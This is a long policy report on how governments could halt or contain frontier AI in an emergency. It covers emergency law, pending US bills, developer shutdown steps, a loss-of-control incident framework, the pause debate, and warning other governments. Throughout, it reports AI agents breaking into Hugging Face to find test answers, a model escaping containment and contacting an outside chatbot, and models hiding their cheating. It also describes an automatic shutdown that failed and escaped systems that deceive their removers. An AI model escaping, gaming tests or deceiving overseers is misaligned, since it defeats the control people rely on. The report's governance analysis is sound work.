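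Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. These limits are good protections against abuse, but the maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is only three months. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British ministers could give orders to many of its leaders and researchers, but they could not order an American data centre to switch off the computers that run its models. The Civil Contingencies Act is under review, so Parliament has a chance to add a power to inspect or pause a dangerous system before the damage is imminent.

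The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a model already on sale. The prospect of losing 450 million potential customers would be a serious threat to a large developer, but withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the developer from running it in the United States.

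Lawyers disagree about the scope of the Act's research exemption. It seems to cover a prototype such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but not "testing in real world conditions". A regulator could argue that an experiment became real-world testing when the agents entered another company's computers. The developer could reply that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. The developer seems to have the better case on the wording alone, so the Commission might have no authority over an unreleased superintelligence until somebody tried to sell it.

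National regulators have sometimes acted faster than the Commission could. Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after making changes. A country with no frontier developer could issue a similar order to protect its own networks, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

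Chinese officials face far fewer legal obstacles. Regulators can suspend a public AI service, and the State Council can approve restrictions on communications across a region. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. The rules on generative AI do not cover systems that a company does not offer to the public, but a developer would hardly use that exemption to refuse a direct instruction from the Communist Party. Officials would struggle more to find out that something was wrong. An official's mistake could also last longer because no independent court could question the order.

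### What bills before Congress would add

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A separate bill on emergency shutdowns dates from July.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would let the government do | Main limit in an emergency |
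|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Refuse approval for an advanced model's release | Licensing begins at release, which may be too late |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Halt a dangerous model, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures begin after 18 months |
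| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Order emergency action through the Department of Homeland Security | The system may already be running outside the developer's control |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure, set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use would fill the largest gap in export controls, because officials could stop a company from using its own model for research. A provisional order would last 45 days and need only a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days and need a written finding, and each renewal would need a new one.

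The risk would have to be "present or impending", and the possible harm about as grave as in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. A system that was evading its developer's control could meet that test. It would be harder to show that automated research that might produce superintelligence in nine months was an imminent danger, even though those months could be the last useful time to act. The power also applies only to developers. An order to the original developer would not stop a thief who was running stolen weights on rented computers.

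Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round. A company of that size that committed one violation for all 45 days would pay at most $450 million, about 0.05% of its value. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which is probably the stronger deterrent for an executive.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing an intelligence explosion. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. CAISI could require developers to maintain human oversight and keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for 18 months officials would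 have to use it without most of the inspections and standards they would need to judge when a halt was necessary. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency authority as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company without that ability could not carry out a legal order to stop.

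None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and it was the only one of the three major bills with a formal Republican backer. The Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch of the accord in September, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

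Whether federal legislation should override state AI laws had been a major obstacle, but sponsors have shifted their position. A Senate draft in September would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The July FRONTIER Act would have replaced parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. None of the three major bills in December would override stronger state laws, so the existing reporting duties could survive.

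### How to prevent abuse

A government that can act within hours, without having to show its evidence, could use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. Some observers suspected such a motive behind the June directive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon carried out its threat to declare the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

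There is evidence for both explanations. Officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things. But they also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, which they would have had less reason to do if they only wanted to hurt Anthropic. They also had some reason to worry, because Anthropic itself had called the first Mythos model too dangerous to release widely.

Even an order made in good faith helps the company's competitors. Customers who lose a model on Friday evening may have moved to another by Monday, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Officials had also cited a finding by Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but sells AI models of its own. A less scrupulous company could exaggerate a rival's problem to get the government to shut the rival down. Officials should therefore run the same test on every comparable model before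 restricting one, unless the danger is spreading too quickly to wait.

Congress could let officials stop a model immediately, then require them to show their evidence to a judge with a security clearance within a few days. If the company's lawyers also had clearances, they could challenge secret evidence without making it public. US surveillance law has a similar rule. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Some people argue for requiring a judge's approval before any order. Judges can approve a warrant within hours, but few could assess a disputed claim about an AI model that fast.

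Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports an emergency power for dangers that existing standards do not cover, with prompt judicial review. The July FRONTIER Act would let a developer demand an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order, and then appeal to a federal court. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order, its restrictions and the conditions for ending them, and send the order to Congress. Under such rules, Anthropic could have forced the government to put its case in writing in June.

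Time limits matter because emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional and a final order together could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding, which is long enough for a false alarm to ruin a small developer. A shorter first order, perhaps two weeks, would make officials return with better evidence soon after the danger appeared.

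The July bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer avoid the hearing by sending an export-control letter that cites the same risk, but they could still send one citing a different reason, such as espionage. The rule could do harm in a real emergency if a judge suspended the order and the government had no other lawful way to act.

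Companies can weaken these laws in the name of fairness. In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". By October it was circulating a draft bill that would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) had asked in August for clear public standards that would still let the government act quickly. Lawmakers could test any proposal by asking whether officials could have used it to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and whether it would have made officials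 explain the June directive.

A government that takes a superintelligent model away from its developer might want to use it, for example to attack a rival's computers or monitor its own citizens, a danger that product recalls do not create. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could require the developer to serve officials before other customers, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would only let officials suspend or restrict the model. Congress could go further and forbid officials to run a model they have ordered a company to stop running, except in supervised safety tests.

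## What developers could be asked to do at once

A developer can take many steps on the day officials call, from saving its logs to switching off a data centre. US law lets officials compel few of these steps quickly, so they would usually have to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic took several of the steps voluntarily in the second half of 2026, which gives some idea of how such steps work in practice. The table lists the requests from mildest to most drastic.

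| Step | Takes effect | Main cost | Reversible? | How officials could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Minutes to hours | Storage and staff time | Yes | Check that automatic deletion is off, and copy the key logs |
| Tighten security around the weights | Hours to cut access, weeks to repair weaknesses | Slower work for researchers | Yes | Try to open the files from an account that has lost access |
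| Increase monitoring | Hours with existing tools, weeks with new ones | About 20% of the computing power it monitors | Yes | Stage a harmless breach and time the alarm |
| Limit the model's access to the internet, tools and accounts | Minutes to hours | Work that needs those connections stops | Yes | Try to reach the outside from the model's environment |
| Delay a release | At once | Lost sales | Yes | See whether customers can get the model |
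| Stop using the model for AI research | Hours to a day | Slower research, and perhaps a lost lead | Yes, except for the lost time | Check accounts, job lists and code history, and interview staff |
| Halt a training run | Minutes to hours | About $7 million a day for 100,000 idle chips | Yes, from the last saved version | Check power use, and look for newer saved versions |
| Withdraw the model from customers | Hours | Up to $180 million a day, plus harm to users | Yes, but some customers will have left | Try to use it |
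| Shut down data centres | Minutes to days | Failure of every other service they run | Days to restart, and some harm may be permanent | Check power use and visit the site |

OpenAI supplied the monitoring estimate. The figure for idle chips assumes a rent of $3 an hour. The withdrawal figure is Anthropic's total revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in July. The other figures are rough estimates for a cooperative company.

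### Steps that leave the work running

Officials could ask for the four mildest steps in their first call, before they know what kind of emergency they face, because asking for them by mistake would do little harm.

A company can cut off an account in minutes, but repairing weak security takes much longer. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems after it postponed its next model and moved staff to security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The total doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests a company with only a few hours should let fewer people and programs reach the weights and leave most repairs for later.

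Officials may also want a company to lock away a particular model. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated its research prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. Locking away a dangerous model is usually better than deleting it, because investigators can still study it later.

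In August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Other AI systems review the model's reasoning and actions during training and tests. OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not used them on the evaluation that led to the break-in, because it had underestimated the model. Officials should therefore ask which work the monitoring does not cover.

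Officials should ask developers for a live test of the automatic shutdown as well as the alarm, because an alarm is only useful if someone or something then stops the model. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

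### Steps that stop the work

Delaying a release protects the public from a model's misuse but leaves the company free to use it. Halting a training run affects only the next model, not those that already exist. In August, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training in response to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that, but had launched Astra by 11 September.

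OpenAI's halt in late September was broader, covering training, evaluations and any use of the company's most capable models with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. That is much closer to what officials would want after an escape, because a model that only answers questions in text has fewer ways to cause harm directly.

Withdrawing a model from customers costs far more than idling the chips that train its successor, and it harms people who rely on the model. Shutting down a data centre is more drastic still. Many developers rent space in buildings that also run other companies' services, so officials should ask which other services would be affected before anyone cuts the power.

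### Matching the step to the emergency

If a system is escaping, the company should first cut the system's outside connections and then stop every copy it can find. Halting the training of a different model would not help contain the escaping one. Withdrawing the product would help only if the escaping system was using it to reach the outside world.

After a theft, the company should restrict access to the weights and preserve the access logs. Nothing it does on its own computers will affect the stolen copy. It may still need to postpone its next training run until it has fixed the security flaw, or the thief could take the new model too.

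When automated research is moving too fast for people to supervise, the company should stop using the model for research and postpone any run that the model designed. Withdrawing the model from the public, as the June directive made Anthropic do, would achieve almost nothing, because the danger comes from the company's internal use of it.

If a model's capability jumps suddenly, officials should ask its developer to delay the release, limit the model's access and test it for a few days. If a rival state is ahead, officials should ask developers to tighten security around their model weights, and should be cautious about asking an American company to stop any of its work.

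A halt may also need to cover more than one company. If the leading developer stops for eight weeks while a competitor three weeks behind carries on at the same pace, the halt delays the dangerous capability by three weeks at most. Officials would then have to make the same request separately to every developer close to the frontier, to avoid creating an illegal agreement. If a system escapes, though, the company that lost control of it should shut it down whatever its competitors are doing.

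### Confirming that a company has complied

Officials can confirm that a model has been withdrawn by trying to log in. Confirming that a training run has halted takes more work. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so inspectors can look for copies saved after the halt. They should also compare the company's list of running jobs with its power and billing records. When inspectors check individual jobs, they should start with the largest, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. A random sample of 300 jobs from a company running 40,000 would include a single forbidden training run less than 1% of the time.

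A ban on using a model for AI research is the hardest to check. The same model, on the same chips, might repair a monitoring tool and then improve the training software, and even honest staff could disagree about which of these counts as research into better models. A ban on all research use, with a few listed exceptions, would be easier to check, especially if each exception had its own account that inspectors can read. But the company would lose some of the model's help with safety work.

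OpenAI's August pause had no such checks. Critics asked what evidence outsiders could see, and some wondered whether other companies might cite safety as their reason for stopping a training run that was going badly. A company that has stopped should want inspectors to confirm it, because its competitors are more likely to stop if they believe it has.

### Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control

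All of these steps assume that the developer can still carry them out. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers what governments should do when it can't. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases, and first separates those where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. No response would work in the impossible cases, so the only remedy is to prepare beforehand, for example by making sure that people can always shut down power stations by hand.

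Where recovery is possible, the best response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape, but AI agents might interact too quickly for people to intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do.

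Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers" for accidents and escalation against adversaries. Circuit breakers are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. In an escalation, officials choose each step deliberately, more senior people authorise the harsher steps, and nobody lifts a measure until they have confirmed that doing so is safe. The incident's severity, graded in three classes, limits how far either response should go.

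| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action at one data centre at most | Automatic off switches, and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, and isolating the system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, and separating parts of a national network | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
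| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdowns | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and production |

A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. OpenAI's did the reverse in September.

In every class, containment comes before removing the threat. Containment stops a system from spreading or acting, but the system may still exist. Officials must then remove it before they restore the networks or computers they shut down, or it will be able to spread or act again. Removal could be simple after an accident if engineers only have to disable the link that let the agents trigger one another. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies or deceive the people trying to remove it. Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure method would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, perhaps until people had replaced the equipment. He doubts that any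 society would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential.

The response can itself be a disaster. Supply chains could fail if networks were down for days. Class 2 measures could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases in which humanity was about to lose control of its future. Under the proposed rule, officials would use a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage those measures would cause.

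Taken literally, that rule would make officials wait too long. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 trillion, and the damage from an escaped system starts at $1 billion and doubles every day. The damage would reach $1 trillion after ten days. If officials acted on the fifth day, they would avoid almost all of it at the same cost. They should compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage they expect it to prevent, not with the damage so far.

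Officials may also struggle to tell whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, which sounds accidental, but OpenAI's models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating, which looks adversarial. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work, along with most of the international questions. Until someone does that work, officials could treat an unclear case as adversarial in Class 0, where caution does little harm. They should demand much better evidence before moving to Class 1, because a wrong guess there could cut off a whole region's hospitals and shops.

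### The argument over slowing down

An emergency halt would be easier to arrange if companies and governments had already agreed on when to slow down. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that eventually had 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not ask anyone to change pace now, though people often describe it as a call for a slowdown.

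The signatories reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be hard to reach. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked every frontier developer to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

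The most specific proposal is a law with a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready.

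The delay would be modest. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that extremely powerful models are six generations away. If each generation had to wait 60 days and all research stopped meanwhile, the delay would be 360 days. But research would continue with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

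Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, got similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's postponement of its training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland used the same underlying model as Gould and Bostock, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, the delays in both analyses are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

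A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model began to speed up research would also allow time for about one investigation like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took eleven weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow only a short test, like METR's of Claude Opus 5.5. In an emergency, a leader could extend a wait that had already begun instead of having to stop research already under way.

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump made the same argument after OpenAI's second halt, saying the country would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei agrees that authoritarian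 states must not build the technology first, and calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he thinks the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Lifland accepts part of the objection but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. He therefore concludes that the United States should pause its AI research now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he thinks American companies should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

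The objection is strong against a long American halt without a deal, but much weaker against a halt of a few weeks, because a country with a lead of several months would still be ahead afterward. The objection also depends on the assumption that the country that builds a superintelligence will control it. If an American system escaped human control, the United States would benefit little from having built it before China.

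Another objection is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. The Trump administration made this objection with its charge of "moat-digging." A waiting period seems a poor way to get such protection, since it would hold back the company with the best model and let the others catch up. Compulsory tests and audits are more suspect, because a small company would find them harder to afford. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. However, Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in October, which is a good reason to judge the company by the legal text it supports and not by its chief executive's essays.

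Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that Amodei's own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast even with a slowdown. The earlier calculation about deaths from delay supports a short halt, but a delay of years is harder to justify, especially if nobody can say what would make the technology safer in the meantime.

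Some critics think Amodei has conceded the danger and then proposed almost nothing. Häggström compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. These critics think the driver should stop. That is right if the edge may be a few metres away, but companies and governments disagree about whether the danger is that close, so the evidence for ending a halt is very important.

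### How a halt would end

The companies that stopped work in 2026 also decide when to restart it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic will judge in January whether it is ready. A company losing millions of dollars a day should not be the only judge of whether an emergency is over. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

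It would be better for government testers to report whether the company had met the conditions, and for the official who requested or ordered the halt to decide whether to end it. The company could choose to stay stopped for longer. Officials should write down the conditions on the first day, before anyone knows whom they will favour, and set a date on which the halt will end unless someone senior gives reasons for extending it.

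The conditions should fit the emergency:

- **Escape.** Investigators have accounted for every known copy and found how the system got out, and an independent team has failed to repeat the escape.
- **Theft.** The company has closed the gap that the thief used. Waiting longer won't bring the weights back.
- **Runaway research.** Staff can explain and reproduce a sample of the model's recent work without its help, as in the Larkfield example.
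- **Capability jump.** Testers have measured the new abilities, and the safeguards have survived serious attempts to break them.

*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough, and on how much testing would show that the danger had passed. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, officials can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. At a company that gives its models 100,000 tasks a day, that could still mean hundreds of failures daily. The tests provide even less assurance if the model can recognise them.

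Restarting in stages would reduce the risk of a mistake. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately froze some of its research, then restored projects one at a time under tighter controls. It also began with smaller training runs so that staff could watch how the models behaved. After the September escape, it decided never to resume training the model responsible and to start a new one with improved methods. Officials could accept a similar compromise, letting the company resume work if it gives up the model that caused the alarm.

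Sometimes the evidence will never settle whether it is safe to restart. Investigators might be unable to prove that no copy of an escaped system survives, or that a model has not hidden some of its abilities. Suppose that an industry-wide halt costs $10 billion a week, and officials still see a 10% chance that restarting would cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from restarting is $1 trillion, as much as a 100-week halt would cost. Waiting that long makes sense only if the time will be used to remove the danger, since a halt that leaves the risk just as high only postpones it.

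Officials should therefore ask each week what another week of the general halt would achieve. At these figures, another week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. New tests, better security or a promising negotiation could each justify an extension. If none of these is under way, officials should either start one or replace the halt with narrower limits, such as keeping the suspect model offline and out of AI research while other work continues.

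A halt that lasts two or three months without an answer is no longer an emergency measure. By then, the choice is between accepting a risk nobody can measure and giving up, perhaps for years, a technology many people want. Elected lawmakers should make that choice in public, and the leader should keep the narrower limits in place until they do.

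## What to tell other governments

A government that learns of a superintelligence emergency must decide how much to tell other governments, including hostile ones. News of a breakthrough could speed up a rival's own work by showing that the breakthrough is possible, or provoke the rival to act before the lead grows. But if the government says nothing, the rival may find out anyway and assume the worst, and if an AI system has escaped, the rival's networks would be unprepared for it. How much the government should disclose depends on whether the emergency is a breakthrough or an escape.

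### Weighing disclosure against silence

Let *D* be the harm a rival's reaction would do if the government told it, and *S* the harm if the rival found out for itself. Let *q* be the chance that it finds out while the government is keeping quiet, and *H* the harm that the rival's help would prevent. Telling the rival is better when

*D* < *qS* + *H*

The table applies this to two cases, with invented figures in arbitrary units of harm.

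| | Escaped system | Sudden lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the government tells the rival (*D*) | 1 | 4 |
| Harm if the rival finds out for itself (*S*) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that it finds out (*q*) | 80% | 30% |
| Harm its help would prevent (*H*) | 5 | 0 |
| Expected harm from silence (*qS* + *H*) | 13 | 3 |
| Better choice | Tell | Stay silent for now |

If an AI system escapes, China will probably find out, because the system may turn up on Chinese computers, where it could look like an American attack. China's help could also be essential. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Even if American and allied engineers removed every copy of the system from their own machines,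 one could survive on Chinese computers, and only people in China could switch it off. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to work with China immediately if an AI agent had escaped.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union kept silent about the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Neighbouring countries lost two days in which they could have protected people, and Western newspapers printed rumours of thousands of deaths. An escaped AI system could cross borders faster than radiation, and its victims would find it harder to trace to its source.

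A sudden lead is easier to hide, and a rival can do little to help with it. With these figures, silence is better if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If spies and leaks create a 5% chance of discovery each week, the cumulative chance passes 40% after about ten weeks and reaches 93% after a year. A government might reasonably keep a lead secret while it tests the model, but it should not plan on keeping the secret for long.

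In July 1945, President Truman had to decide how much to tell Joseph Stalin about the atomic bomb. Eight days after the first test, he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but gave no details. The remark did not reassure Stalin, who already knew about the project from his spies. According to Marshal Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin decided that day to speed up the Soviet project.

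A government can disclose that a lead exists without explaining how the developer achieved it, and the method should almost always stay secret. A rival government most needs to know how the first government intends to use the lead, but it has little reason to believe a promise. The promise would be more convincing if the rival could check part of it, for example by seeing that American forces had not moved or that a data centre's power use had fallen.

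*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players advising the US president reacted to this kind of news in another RAND exercise. In six runs, the players learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. The players first had to judge whether these claims were credible. Their advice then depended on how much they thought the first country to build AGI would gain. Players who most feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

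The players all took the American side, but Chinese officials who heard about an American lead would have to make the same judgments. If they thought the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage, sabotage could seem prudent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note in *AI National Security Scenarios* that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, in which each power would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. An American message about a lead should therefore explain why China still has time to negotiate.

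After a theft of model weights, what to tell another government depends on who stole them. If a criminal gang has the weights, China is a potential victim, and its police might help find them. If China is the main suspect, a message to Beijing would reveal what investigators know, so officials should cut off the thief's access before sending one.

### Whom to tell first

The government should usually tell allies first, then countries that host the developer's data centres, then China, and finally international bodies. If an AI system has escaped, officials may have to make the first three calls at almost the same time. The timings below are rough judgments.

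| | Channel | Evidence to send | After an escape | After a sudden lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | Leaders' calls, intelligence services and testing bodies | Logs, and tests they can repeat | Within an hour | Within days |
| Countries hosting data centres | The head of government and the national cyber agency | The sites affected, and the jobs to stop | Within an hour | When a site needs protection |
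| China | The AI incident channel and a call between leaders | Signs of the system that Chinese engineers can look for, and ways to block it | Within hours | Before the secret is likely to come out |
| International bodies | A written notice, then a public statement | An unclassified summary | Within a day | When the public hears |

Close allies can check the evidence. Britain's AISI might repeat a test overnight, and China would be more likely to believe a warning that a second government had confirmed. But each additional government might leak the information. If each has a 3% chance of doing so, telling three allies creates a 9% chance of a leak, and telling 20 raises it to 46%. That is a strong reason to tell very few governments about a lead in AI, but if a model has escaped, delaying the warning would do much more damage than a leak.

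Allied leaders also have their own contacts with the companies. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. The group discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure, according to Tanner and colleagues, who call the invitation unprecedented. The executives attended as guests, so the leaders could question them but not compel answers. The summit's AI discussions also covered sharing information about incidents, but the texts the leaders adopted did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's existing reporting framework for AI developers.

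The summit opened three days after the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide. Allies whose companies had just lost access had some reason to doubt the next American warning, because the US government had not published the evidence behind the directive. Briefing allies privately before such an order would take little effort.

Host countries need the most specific message, because American officials can't order a foreign data centre to switch off. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, where OpenAI is a partner in a very large data-centre project, only the local authorities could force a shutdown. The request should name the building, its operator and the computing jobs to stop, and say which other services might fail.

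After an AI system escapes, the message to China should include something that Chinese engineers can verify for themselves, such as the addresses the system contacts or the pattern of its attacks. Without that, Chinese officials might suspect that the United States had launched a cyberattack and invented an accident to excuse it. The message should not explain how the developer trained the system. The message would still reveal that an American company had built a very capable system, but China would probably learn that from the escape anyway.

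International bodies come last because they are slow. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in July 2026, but it will not meet again until May 2027. A notice through the UN would still reach many governments that U.S. officials had overlooked.

### The channels between Washington and Beijing

By December 2026, the United States and China had several ways to talk about an AI emergency, and most had serious weaknesses.

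| Channel | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001 | No AI specialists |
| Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon dispute of 2023 | A call needs 48 hours' notice |
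| Economic talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Bessent proposed AI incident alerts there on 20 September 2026 | Meets by appointment |
| AI dialogue | Created in September to discuss risks and benefits | Meets by appointment |
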